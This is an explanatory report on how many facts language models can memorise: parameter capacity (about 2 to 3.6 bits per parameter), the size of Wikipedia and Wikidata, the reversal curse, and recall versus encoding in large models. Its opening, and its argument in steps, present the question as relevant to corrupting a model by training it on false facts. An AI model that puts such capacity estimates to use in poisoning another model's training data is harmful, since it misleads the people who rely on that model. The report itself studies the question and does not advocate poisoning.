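# Can a language model memorise an encyclopaedia? Capacity, training cost and the limits of memorisation as a fix

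## Memorising a list and memorising an encyclopaedia

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue any text it receives with words likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models, and much of what people ask them is factual. Training works for a small set of facts. For example, a developer who wants a model to name all of the roughly 195 national capitals can train it on the list until it does. English Wikipedia, however, has more than seven million articles. It is much less obvious that repeated training could cover a domain of that size, and there is an argument that it could not, however much the developer spends.

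The argument matters to people who want to make a model more accurate by training it on correct facts, and also to anyone who might want to corrupt one by training it on false facts. Both groups need to know how much of a large domain they can cover this way.

### How a model picks up facts

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that does come next more probable. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. Texts about France often have "Paris" after "the capital of France is", and each time the program adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" more probable there, so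 the model learns the answer without anyone entering it in a table of capitals.

This long first stage is pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. According to Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, the model usually stores facts in pre-training, and fine-tuning enables it to recall them in reply to a question. If the model didn't store a fact in pre-training, fine-tuning on other material is unlikely to help it give that fact in an answer.

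A model answers closed-book when it relies on its parameters alone, without a search engine or other documents. The whole argument concerns closed-book answers. When the parameters do not hold a fact, the model can still produce a fluent, confident sentence. Researchers call that sentence a hallucination if it is false.

A "fact" here means a statement of the form (subject, relation, value), such as (France, capital, Paris). This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, but it makes facts countable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) use the same form in *Physics of Language Models*, and concede that "one piece of human knowledge" is hard to define in general. Much of any encyclopaedia fits the form badly. An account of why a war broke out, for example, is more than a list of such statements. But dates, places, names and numbers fit it well, and these are the mistakes people most easily catch a model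 making.

An arbitrary fact is one that can't be worked out from other facts or from a rule, so a model has to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li built their experiments almost entirely from such facts. They invented people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. They set a sixth attribute, the city where the person works, to the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned where each company has its headquarters can infer the work city from the employer, but it has to learn the other five attributes separately for each person.

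The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. The experiment has 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. The five random attributes together take about 47 bits per person, not counting the name, and the working city adds no more.

Real facts are often only partly predictable. A Hungarian surname makes a Hungarian birthplace likelier but doesn't identify the town. Using a table of real companies, Lu and colleagues found that their models could guess some facts they had never seen, and did so best when the question gave a clue to the answer. Where the link between question and answer was weak, the models had to memorise each case. A person who knows the longitudes of two companies can subtract to get the gap between them, but models trained on both the longitudes and the gaps stored them much as if they were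 unrelated. A fact that could be derived from others may therefore still take up room in the parameters.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. One epoch can include many exposures to the same fact, though people often confuse the two terms. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a single pass through Wikipedia might show a model the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and a single pass through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, might show it a million times. An obscure mayor's birthday might appear once in either. The training budget is the computation a developer has available for training. Doubling either the size of the model or the amount of text it processes roughly doubles the computation needed.

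### How big the reference works are

The English Wikipedia had 7,154,495 articles on 20 March 2026, by its own count. They contained over 5 billion words, an average of about 717 per article. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that one person would need about 38 years to read them all. Prose is not divided into separate facts, so the word count is a poor guide to how many facts a model would have to store.

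Wikidata, a database run alongside Wikipedia, comes closer to a count because it records facts in structured form. Each thing it describes (a person, a town, a gene, a journal article) is an item, with statements such as "capital: Paris" attached. Wikidata had over 117 million items in May 2025, according to Patel-Schneider's *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*. Counts made between 2022 and early 2025 put the number of statements at roughly 1.65 to 1.7 billion.

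Some sources give much larger figures for Wikidata because they count database triples. BigDATAwire (2025) reported about 16 billion, and Patel-Schneider gives about 20 billion for the full downloadable copy of October 2024. This report defines a fact as a kind of triple, but the triples in those figures are the units in which a particular type of database stores its contents. One statement takes several of them, so Wikidata holds fewer facts than either figure.

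The query service's *User Manual* uses a national capital as its example. To record that Washington has been the capital of the United States since 17 November 1800, the database creates an entry that stands for the statement. One triple links the United States to that entry, another links the entry to Washington, and a third attaches the date. The full copy also has a triple linking the country directly to its capital, for users who want no detail, and further triples for the statement's sources and its rank (whether editors prefer it to rival values).

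The database also contains material that adds no new information about the world. In April 2018 it held 4.9 billion triples for about 415 million statements. About 1.3 billion of the triples, over a quarter, were short descriptions of items in several hundred languages, and another 480 million only marked what type of record something was.

The number of facts in Wikidata is therefore above 1.65 billion, because a detail like the 1800 date is arguably a fact in its own right, but well below 16 billion. The best-known estimate of what memorising Wikidata would take, by Lu and colleagues, is 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs. They took the number of facts to be about 15 billion, which is roughly the number of triples. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could hold rose in proportion to its parameters. By the same proportion, 1.65 billion facts would need about 110 billion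 parameters, about a ninth of their estimate. This correction is rough, and it assumes that their trend, which they fitted on small models, holds at sizes they never trained.

Wikidata's contents are also lopsided. About a third of its items have been records of scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), an opinion piece by a contributor who works on that part of the project. The relation that editors have used most often is "cites work", with more than 313 million uses by October 2026. These citations are close to perfectly arbitrary facts, and hardly anyone will ever ask a chatbot about them, so few users would notice if a model lacked them all.

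### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case against covering an encyclopaedia by training runs as follows.

1. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and those parameters can hold only a finite amount of information.
2. Each arbitrary fact takes up some of that room separately, and the model needs many exposures to a fact before it reliably stores it.
3. A domain the size of an encyclopaedia contains more arbitrary facts than any training budget can teach.
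4. So a change to a model that works by memorising facts, whether true or false ones, reaches only part of such a domain.

Hardly anyone disputes the finite capacity in step 1. People can dispute the amount, which has been measured in bits per parameter. Experiments support step 2, though some facts are partly guessable. Lu and colleagues found that their models could accurately memorise almost nothing in fewer than about 35 epochs, whereas ordinary pre-training often lasts only one. Their largest model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so we would need further evidence to apply the exact number of epochs to big models.

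The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is also the step that most overstates the evidence. Suppose that a model needs 1,000 exposures to a fact and that each exposure takes a ten-word sentence. Memorising the 195 capitals then takes about two million words of training text, a tiny fraction of one English Wikipedia. Memorising Wikidata's 1.65 billion statements takes about 16 trillion words, more than 3,000 Wikipedias. The model has to grow as well. If capacity rises in proportion to parameters, a domain ten times as large needs ten times the text and a model ten times the size, and so about a hundred times the computation. Success with a short list is therefore a poor guide to success with a long one. But a finite list still needs only finite computation, so "more than any budget" can only mean more than anyone could or would spend. Lu and colleagues make a weaker claim than step 3.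 They call memorising all public facts "almost implausible for a general pre-training setting", which leaves room for an unusually rich developer to do it in an unusual setting.

Step 4 follows only for changes that work by memorising. Through memorisation alone, training a model on 10,000 corrected facts corrects only those 10,000 facts. If the training also changed how the model answers in general, for example by making it more likely to admit ignorance or to make things up, the effect could extend to facts it wasn't trained on, however large the domain.

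### Three things "covered" can mean

Whether step 3 is true depends on what it would take to cover the domain, and people who disagree about step 3 often have different domains in mind.

The easiest target is a fixed snapshot, such as English Wikipedia as it stood on 20 March 2026. The list of facts is closed, and in principle someone could test a model on all of them. The argument is weaker on this reading. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. Their estimate of the contents is less certain than the rest of their work, because they counted about 20 billion words and say only that they "believe" these contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor before a snapshot of Wikipedia exceeded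 the capacity of the largest models. If capacity is not the obstacle, the remaining obstacle is the cost of training the model on each fact enough times. Researchers have tried to teach a model all of Wikipedia, so there is some evidence on this question.

Memorising every fact on record anywhere is a more demanding target. Lu and colleagues point out that Wikidata is only a sample of those facts, and a company table they used shows how small a sample it is. The table came from a single commercial data firm and had 10 million rows and 22 columns. If every cell is filled, it holds about 210 million facts, roughly an eighth of the number of statements in Wikidata. Wikidata's size also doesn't measure how many facts were available to include. Bluerasberry, who has a declared interest in seeing the database grow, complains that for ten years the project turned away contributors and large uploads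 because its query software could not cope. Land registries, parts catalogues, court dockets and match results would push the total far higher, and nobody has a good figure for it. The claim that the facts exceed any budget looks much stronger for this target, although it can't be proved by arithmetic without a total. It is also unclear who would want a model to memorise records such as parts catalogues.

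An open domain that keeps changing is the hardest to memorise. Seets and colleagues report that people and bots edited Wikipedia 5.7 times a second on average in 2024, or nearly half a million times a day. Many of those edits only fix a link or a comma. But the English edition also grew from 5.9 million articles at the start of 2020 to 6.9 million at the start of 2025, about 550 a day, and its most-edited article, a list of personnel at the wrestling company WWE, has more than 59,000 revisions. Wikidata has been growing by about a billion triples a year, according to its *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. Ordinary training stops at some date and leaves the parameters fixed. Even a model that had stored the March 2026 snapshot perfectly would have been out of date within minutes, however much spare capacity it had. For an open domain, the conclusion in step 4 therefore holds even if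 the claims about capacity and cost turn out to be wrong, because the facts the model lacks did not exist when its training ended.

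## What it means to have memorised a fact

The share of an encyclopaedia that a model has memorised depends on the test, because a model can complete a sentence from its training text and still fail a question about the same fact. The argument so far has left out this difference and counted each fact as either memorised or not.

An invented capital makes the differences easy to see, because no model can have met it before. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", together with statements about the animal each city is famous for (Copperton has a lion). After this training, a model might manage any or all of the following:

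- repeat the training sentence, by continuing "The capital city of Andoria is" with "Copperton";
- answer a rephrased question, such as "What is Andoria's capital called?";
- answer the reverse question, "Which country's capital is Copperton?";
- use the fact in reasoning, for example to answer "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?", which also requires the fact about the lion.

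The training text covered twenty such countries and stated each fact in ten ways. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then answered every simple question correctly, but only 52.5% of the reverse questions and 38.8% of those that combined two facts. The 70-billion-parameter version did no better on either type, though Zhang and colleagues trained it with a method that adjusts fewer parameters. The models also gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the sentence without "not". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned which words go together.

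Text that worked like a puzzle gave much better results. Each passage gave several cities a colour and then stated the colour of Andoria's capital without naming the city. The smaller Llama model trained on these passages correctly answered 97.5% of the reverse questions and 92.5% of the two-fact questions. So how well a model can use what it has learned about the same twenty capitals can depend on the text it was trained on.

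### Forcing in a short list

A model can easily learn to repeat a short list, even a list of nonsense. In *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and replaced the answers with strings of 32 random characters. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on these pairs. After about 100 epochs, its error on the random answers was close to zero, as was the error of a copy trained on the true answers. If the characters were letters and digits, each string holds about 165 bits, three and a half times the 47 bits that describe a person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

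Li and colleagues expected the nonsense to damage the model's other answers, but it mostly didn't. The model still answered that cats should drink water and that the victims of the Salem witch trials were hanged, although the training had included neither question. It wrongly answered that men have more ribs than women, but the copy trained on true answers also got that question wrong.

The experiment was small. It used a subset of the question set, and the paper prints only a handful of examples as evidence for the unrelated answers. The researchers worked at Lamini, a company promoting its own method of "memory tuning", and their conclusion that models can memorise "large datasets of facts" goes well beyond what a test of this size can support. The evidence that the model learned the strings is its low error on the training pairs, which shows only that it could repeat them. Still, the experiment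 makes it very plausible that a developer could force a model to memorise 195 capitals without wrecking it.

### Reciting a fact without being able to answer questions about it

A model that fits its training text perfectly may be unable to answer even a simple question about it. In a companion to their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. To teach the models the question format, they then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half.

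When continuing the biographies, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but their accuracy on the questions was close to zero. On one set of biographies it averaged 9.7%, and much of that came from birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model with 682 million parameters, about 6,800 per person, and showed it every biography 1,350 times. It did no better, so a lack of capacity or repetition can't explain the failure.

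To find the cause, they trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. The classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently stored the employer as what follows a particular birth date, city, university and subject, instead of attaching it to the person. A question that contains only the person's name includes none of those preceding details. For Andoria, the equivalent would be a model that produces "Copperton" only after reciting the whole paragraph in which the capital appeared.

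When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%, and the classifier could predict all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

Real training text has other features that may make facts easier to retrieve than in the basic experiment. With question-and-answer pairs mixed in from the start, the models answered 86.6% of questions about people who had only one biography and no questions of their own in training. Adding some "celebrities", with many varied biographies each, also improved the answers about people with just one. The web contains many questions and many varied accounts of famous people, so a fact that appears in a single document may be easier to retrieve from a commercial model than from these small ones, although the experiment doesn't show how much easier.

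### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to the failure on questions like "Which country's capital is Copperton?" The researchers fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure with their biographies.

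Zhang and colleagues' models did better than this on reverse questions, perhaps because there were only twenty countries and cities to choose from and each prompt included five worked examples.

Reversing a sentence is a fair test only when the reverse follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) restricts the term "reversal curse" to such cases. "Copperton is the capital of Andoria" qualifies, because it implies that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. But someone who learns that Marie is a chemist has not learned that "Marie" is the answer to "Who is a chemist?"

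Where the reverse does follow, the problem seems to be word order. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions, and the failures did not come from misunderstanding the inverse relation. A model learns only to predict what comes next, so a sentence that mentions Andoria before Copperton trains it to produce "Copperton" given "Andoria", but not the reverse. Famous facts appear in both orders somewhere on the web, but rare ones often don't, which is why Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, expect the problem to persist in models trained on trillions of tokens.

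Changing the training can reduce the problem, but the way it does so is discouraging for anyone hoping to store each fact only once. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Models given standard training scored near 0% on reverse questions, even though many of the other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. Models trained with the hiding methods scored between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the data. When the researchers never hid the first name in the sentence, the score fell back to 0%, because the model had not practised producing that name.

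Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse. With one of the methods, the two looked no more closely linked than two unrelated facts. They infer that the model stores each direction as a separate entry, though they tested only for linear links and could have missed a more complicated one. If they are right, a fact that users can look up in either direction takes two entries, which at most doubles the number of entries a domain needs. Many of the reverse entries would be of little use, since few people will ask who was born on a given day in a given town.

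### Using a fact in reasoning

The last ability on the list can fail even when recall is perfect. In their study of what they call knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy and fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. It could not learn this from 25,000 examples unless it first wrote out the month. On comparisons, such as whose university ranks higher, accuracy was barely above chance for attributes with 100 possible values, even after 2.5 million examples.

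The 2023 version of GPT-4 had the same weakness. It gave the birth date of 99% of 4,779 celebrities with Wikipedia pages, but when asked whether the birth month was even, it was right only 50.7% of the time, no better than chance. Given the birth date, city and occupation, it named the celebrity 42% of the time.

GPT-4 did answer such questions correctly when it wrote out the relevant facts first. Many newer models write intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning, before every answer. The old failure matters less for these models, provided they can recall the separate facts. Writing intermediate text did not help with reverse search in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Accuracy stayed near zero whatever the prompt, unless the training text had contained the facts in reverse.

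### WikiProfile: stored facts and facts a model can recall

Most of these experiments used invented facts, and many used small models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, applies the same distinctions to real facts and large commercial models. It separates encoding (the fact is somewhere in the parameters) from recall (the model can produce it when asked). An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is one it stored but can't recall.

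Their test set, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. If Andoria were real, two of the questions about its capital would test encoding. In one, the model would receive the opening of the Wikipedia article on Andoria, cut off just before the word "Copperton", and have to continue it. In the other, a direct question would replace the unfinished sentence. Four more questions would test knowledge without the passage, using two wordings of "What is the capital of Andoria?" and two of "Which country's capital is Copperton?" The remaining four would be multiple-choice versions of those.

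Each model gave eight responses to each question, and another model graded them. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. The definitions are then as follows:

- A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, with thinking switched off.
- A fact is *known* if the model passes all four of the direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues measured this both with and without thinking.

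The 13 models tested produced about 4.5 million responses. The table gives results for six of these models. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller models from Google, and the figure after each name is the number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
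| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of them (elsewhere the paper gives this range as 26–34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. In the Gemma family, the larger models had stored far more than the smaller ones, as expected if capacity grows with the number of parameters. But even the largest could recall only about half of what it had stored.

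In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that the same models had not encoded, so thinking seems mainly to help a model reach stored facts, and to a lesser extent to help it work out the answer or guess well. Calderon and colleagues also checked whether thinking merely produced more varied guesses, one of which might be right. Thinking made these models' correct answers more consistent, which varied guessing would not do. It made correct answers less consistent in the Gemma models, which had not been trained to think and were only instructed to reason step by step.

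In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that thinking lets a model answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never answers correctly. But a model that invents a fact while thinking is more likely to end with a false answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that training which rewards correct answers can teach them to do it better. Step 4 of the argument doesn't apply to this kind of training, because a model that learns to search its own parameters better can improve on facts that this training didn't cover.

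The reversal curse looks much milder in Calderon and colleagues' study than in controlled experiments. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but are less able to recall it in reverse.

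The multiple-choice result only weakly supports that conclusion. If the options for "Which country's capital is Copperton?" include Andoria, a model can choose correctly by knowing only the forward fact, that Andoria's capital is Copperton. The original experiments also used facts that appeared in only one order, whereas many of the WikiProfile facts have probably appeared on the web in both. So the milder result doesn't contradict Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that each direction needs its own training.

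### Is Wikipedia already in the parameters?

If the WikiProfile figures held for the whole of Wikipedia, step 3 of the argument would be largely wrong for a fixed snapshot, because ordinary pre-training would already have stored nearly all of the snapshot. Most of the remaining errors would be failures of recall. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that bigger models and more data may now improve accuracy less than better use of what models have stored. Fine-tuning a model on a list of Wikipedia facts would, in many cases, make stored facts easier to recall rather than add new ones.

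However, the encoding test is fairly easy to pass. The passage before the missing word has a median length of 100 words, which can narrow down the answer a good deal. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, but they relied on a language model to identify them. The passage also recreates the conditions of training so closely that the biography models, which could recite employers but not answer questions about them, would have passed. Passing shows that the information is in the parameters, but a user who asks a question without such a passage may get no benefit from it.

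The gap between encoding and knowledge comes partly from the scoring, since encoding requires one success out of two and knowledge requires four out of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question independently, with or without a passage, would score 99% on encoding and 66% on knowledge. That is fairly close to the real results, even though such a model would have no special difficulty with recall. Real failures are not independent and are concentrated on reverse questions and little-read articles, so the gap can't be only an artefact of the scoring, but its size does depend on the definitions. About 35% of the facts GPT-5 had encoded did not count as known, and that figure falls to 17% if we count only the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding test.

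The 2,150 facts also probably don't represent Wikipedia as a whole. They come from the opening paragraphs of articles, which contain the most important information and are the part other websites are most likely to repeat. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded. They began the question-writing stage with 5,000 candidates and dropped more than half because at least one of the fact's questions was ambiguous or had more than one answer. They did not test facts from further down the page. However, low readership made little difference to whether facts were encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles.

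Even a perfect result on Wikipedia would be weak evidence about larger domains. Calderon and colleagues point out that developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text. Developers have no similar reason to favour land records or Wikidata's citation links, many of which may appear in a model's training text only once or not at all.

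## How many facts fit in a model's parameters

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but their test didn't measure how many more it could hold. We can calculate the smallest model that could hold a given list of facts, and experiments show how close real training comes to that minimum.

### The counting bound

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Identifying one of V equally likely values therefore takes log₂(V) bits, which is 1 bit for a coin toss, 6.6 bits for one of 100 values and 13.3 bits for one of 10,000.

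Suppose that a developer wants a model to store N arbitrary facts, and that each fact could have any of V values. There are then V^N possible lists of answers (V multiplied by itself N times). Two copies of a model that have learned different lists must differ somewhere in their parameters, because otherwise they would give the same answers. If the model has P parameters and each can hold b bits, the parameters have 2^(bP) possible settings. There must be at least as many settings as lists, so

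P ≥ N × log₂(V) / b

This minimum applies to any model design and training method. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) calls it a standard result and proves it. However, the minimum applies only to arbitrary facts. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one particular list has no such minimum, because a programmer could write that list into the model's code and store nothing in the parameters.

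If a developer stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, b can't exceed 16, and setting b = 16 in the formula gives the size below which a model can't possibly memorise the list. Trained models hold much less than that. Experiments suggest about 2 bits of facts per parameter, so setting b = 2 gives an estimate of how large a model has to be in practice. The formula's rate of growth also seems right, because *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a block of a transformer, the design behind most language models, can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which grows at the same rate.

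If V = 10,000 and b = 2, the 195 capitals need about 2,600 bits, or 1,300 parameters. The 15 billion triples that Lu and colleagues took as the size of Wikidata need about 200 billion bits, or 100 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues estimated ten times as many parameters, using models with much shorter training. With the better count of 1.65 billion statements, Wikidata needs about 22 billion bits, or 11 billion parameters, which is less than half the size of the largest Gemma 3 model in the WikiProfile study.

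The 10,000 is an assumption. Some Wikidata relations have only a few possible values, while "cites work" could point to any of tens of millions of articles. The table shows how the answer changes with V. In its last row, the value of every fact could be any of Wikidata's 117 million items.

| Possible values (V) | Bits per fact | Parameters for 195 capitals | Parameters for 1.65 billion statements | Parameters for 15 billion triples |
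|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 98 | 0.8 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 100 | 6.6 | 650 | 5.5 billion | 50 billion |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1,300 | 11 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 1,900 | 16 billion | 150 billion |
| 117 million | 26.8 | 2,600 | 22 billion | 201 billion |

The model size needed grows with the logarithm of V, the number of possible values, so squaring V only doubles the size. An error in V therefore matters much less than an error in the number of facts, where a ninefold error changes the size ninefold.

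The formula leaves out the names. A model also has to learn which people or companies exist, and Allen-Zhu and Li's version of the bound has a separate term for this. The term is usually small. When they drew names for 10 million people from 160 million possible names, it added about 4 bits per person to the 47.6 bits for the person's attributes and pronoun.

### Two bits per parameter

The value b = 2 comes mainly from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. They trained models from scratch on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with small updates. The researchers had 50 sentence wordings for each attribute, and they chose the wording and sentence order afresh each time a person appeared. A model could therefore train on the same person's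 biography 1,000 times without the same paragraph appearing twice.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured what the models had stored by the probability they assigned to each correct value. Counting correct answers would have been a poor measure, because a model that has narrowed a birth date down to two days has learned almost everything about it but will still give the wrong day half the time. With 67,200 possible dates, a birth date is worth about 16 bits. A model that gives the correct date a probability of one half has one bit of uncertainty left and gets credit for 15, while a model that gives every date the same probability has learned nothing and gets no credit. They added up the credits for all the names and attributes, ignored the rest of the wording, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

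With 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter whatever the number of people, and no model held more than 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned the data almost perfectly. Because the wording of the biographies varied so much, the models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions. Only models at the capacity limit were noticeably worse at answering questions than at completing the biographies.

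The design of the model made little difference to its capacity. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each token separately. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers, the rest of the model still held about 2 bits per parameter, although many researchers have thought of those layers as the place where a model stores its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward layers and uses only a few of them for each token. With 32 alternatives, the model used under a tenth of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter fell only by a factor of 1.3.

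Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested models that pass each text through the same layers several times before producing a word. The repetition made the models much better at combining facts, but they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without it. So extra computation on the same parameters doesn't seem to increase the number of facts a model can store.

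Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of trained models to see how much precision the facts needed. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost almost nothing, so the models were using about a quarter of the space in 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used a standard software package for this and suggest that training the model with the rounding in place might preserve more.

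### Fewer exposures and junk text

A model can store 2 bits per parameter only if it sees each fact many times and the training text is clean. For commercial models, most facts meet neither condition. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Models with a more elaborate feed-forward layer, such as Meta's LLaMA, stored up to 1.3 times less than that.

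Mixing in junk did far more damage. In these experiments, one-eighth of the training text was useful biographies and the rest was junk biographies of people drawn from a separate set of 100 million. Each junk person appeared so rarely, often less than once in the text of ten training runs, that the model learned almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful person, the models stored about one-twentieth as much about the useful people as they did without the junk.

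More repetition recovered most of the loss. So did putting a special marker in front of every useful biography. The model learned to give more weight to the text after the marker, without being given its meaning. A developer could do the same for real text by putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The table converts the paper's results into bits per parameter, and into the model size needed to hold Wikidata's 1.65 billion statements at 13.3 bits each.

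| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 1,000 | 2 | 11 billion |
| Useful text only | 100 | 1 | 22 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 | 440 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 | 66 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 0.67 | 33 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 29 billion |
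| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 | 44 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 | 22 billion |

The models stored hardly any of the junk in their parameters, but it made them learn the useful facts more slowly. The 20-fold loss is therefore evidence about how much training the models need, and gives little reason to think that the useful facts would not fit.

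The junk was also an extreme case, since it consisted entirely of random facts that almost never recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to web pages that list product serial numbers. When they instead used junk made of endless variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. Web text contains both kinds of material, so the loss in ordinary pre-training probably lies between none and 20-fold, but the experiments don't show where.

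### Could a 7-billion-parameter model hold Wikipedia?

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that a model of this size could hold English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, but they didn't measure how much information either contains. They started from 4.5 billion words of Wikipedia. For the textbooks, they looked up the catalogues of three large publishers, judged that 100,000 books would cover everything, and assumed 160,000 words per book, which makes 16 billion words. They gave no calculation for converting the total of 20.5 billion words to fewer than 14 billion bits.

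The paper's claim can be roughly checked against its sample biography, which has 54 words and conveys about 50 bits, or roughly one bit per word. If Wikipedia and the textbooks were equally dense, they would contain about 20 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take about 10 billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be slightly too small. English Wikipedia alone, with its 5 billion words, would need about 2.5 billion parameters.

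Real articles could be more or less dense than the sample. A table of football results has more arbitrary facts per word than a biography, whereas an article on the causes of a war contains more repetition, explanation and qualification. The same fact also often appears in several articles. But even a large error in the estimate would not change the conclusion. At ten bits of arbitrary information per word, a model would still need only about 25 billion parameters to store Wikipedia.

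### The 3.6-bit figure

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) give a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, after training hundreds of GPT-style models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

The researchers wanted to separate what a model has memorised about its particular training texts from what it has learned about language in general. A model that completes "the capital of France is" may have memorised one sentence, or it may have learned the fact from many. They therefore trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could predict only what they had memorised. They increased the amount of data until the models could store no more. Models trained on ordinary text also memorised until they were full, then memorised less about individual texts as they began to learn general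 patterns.

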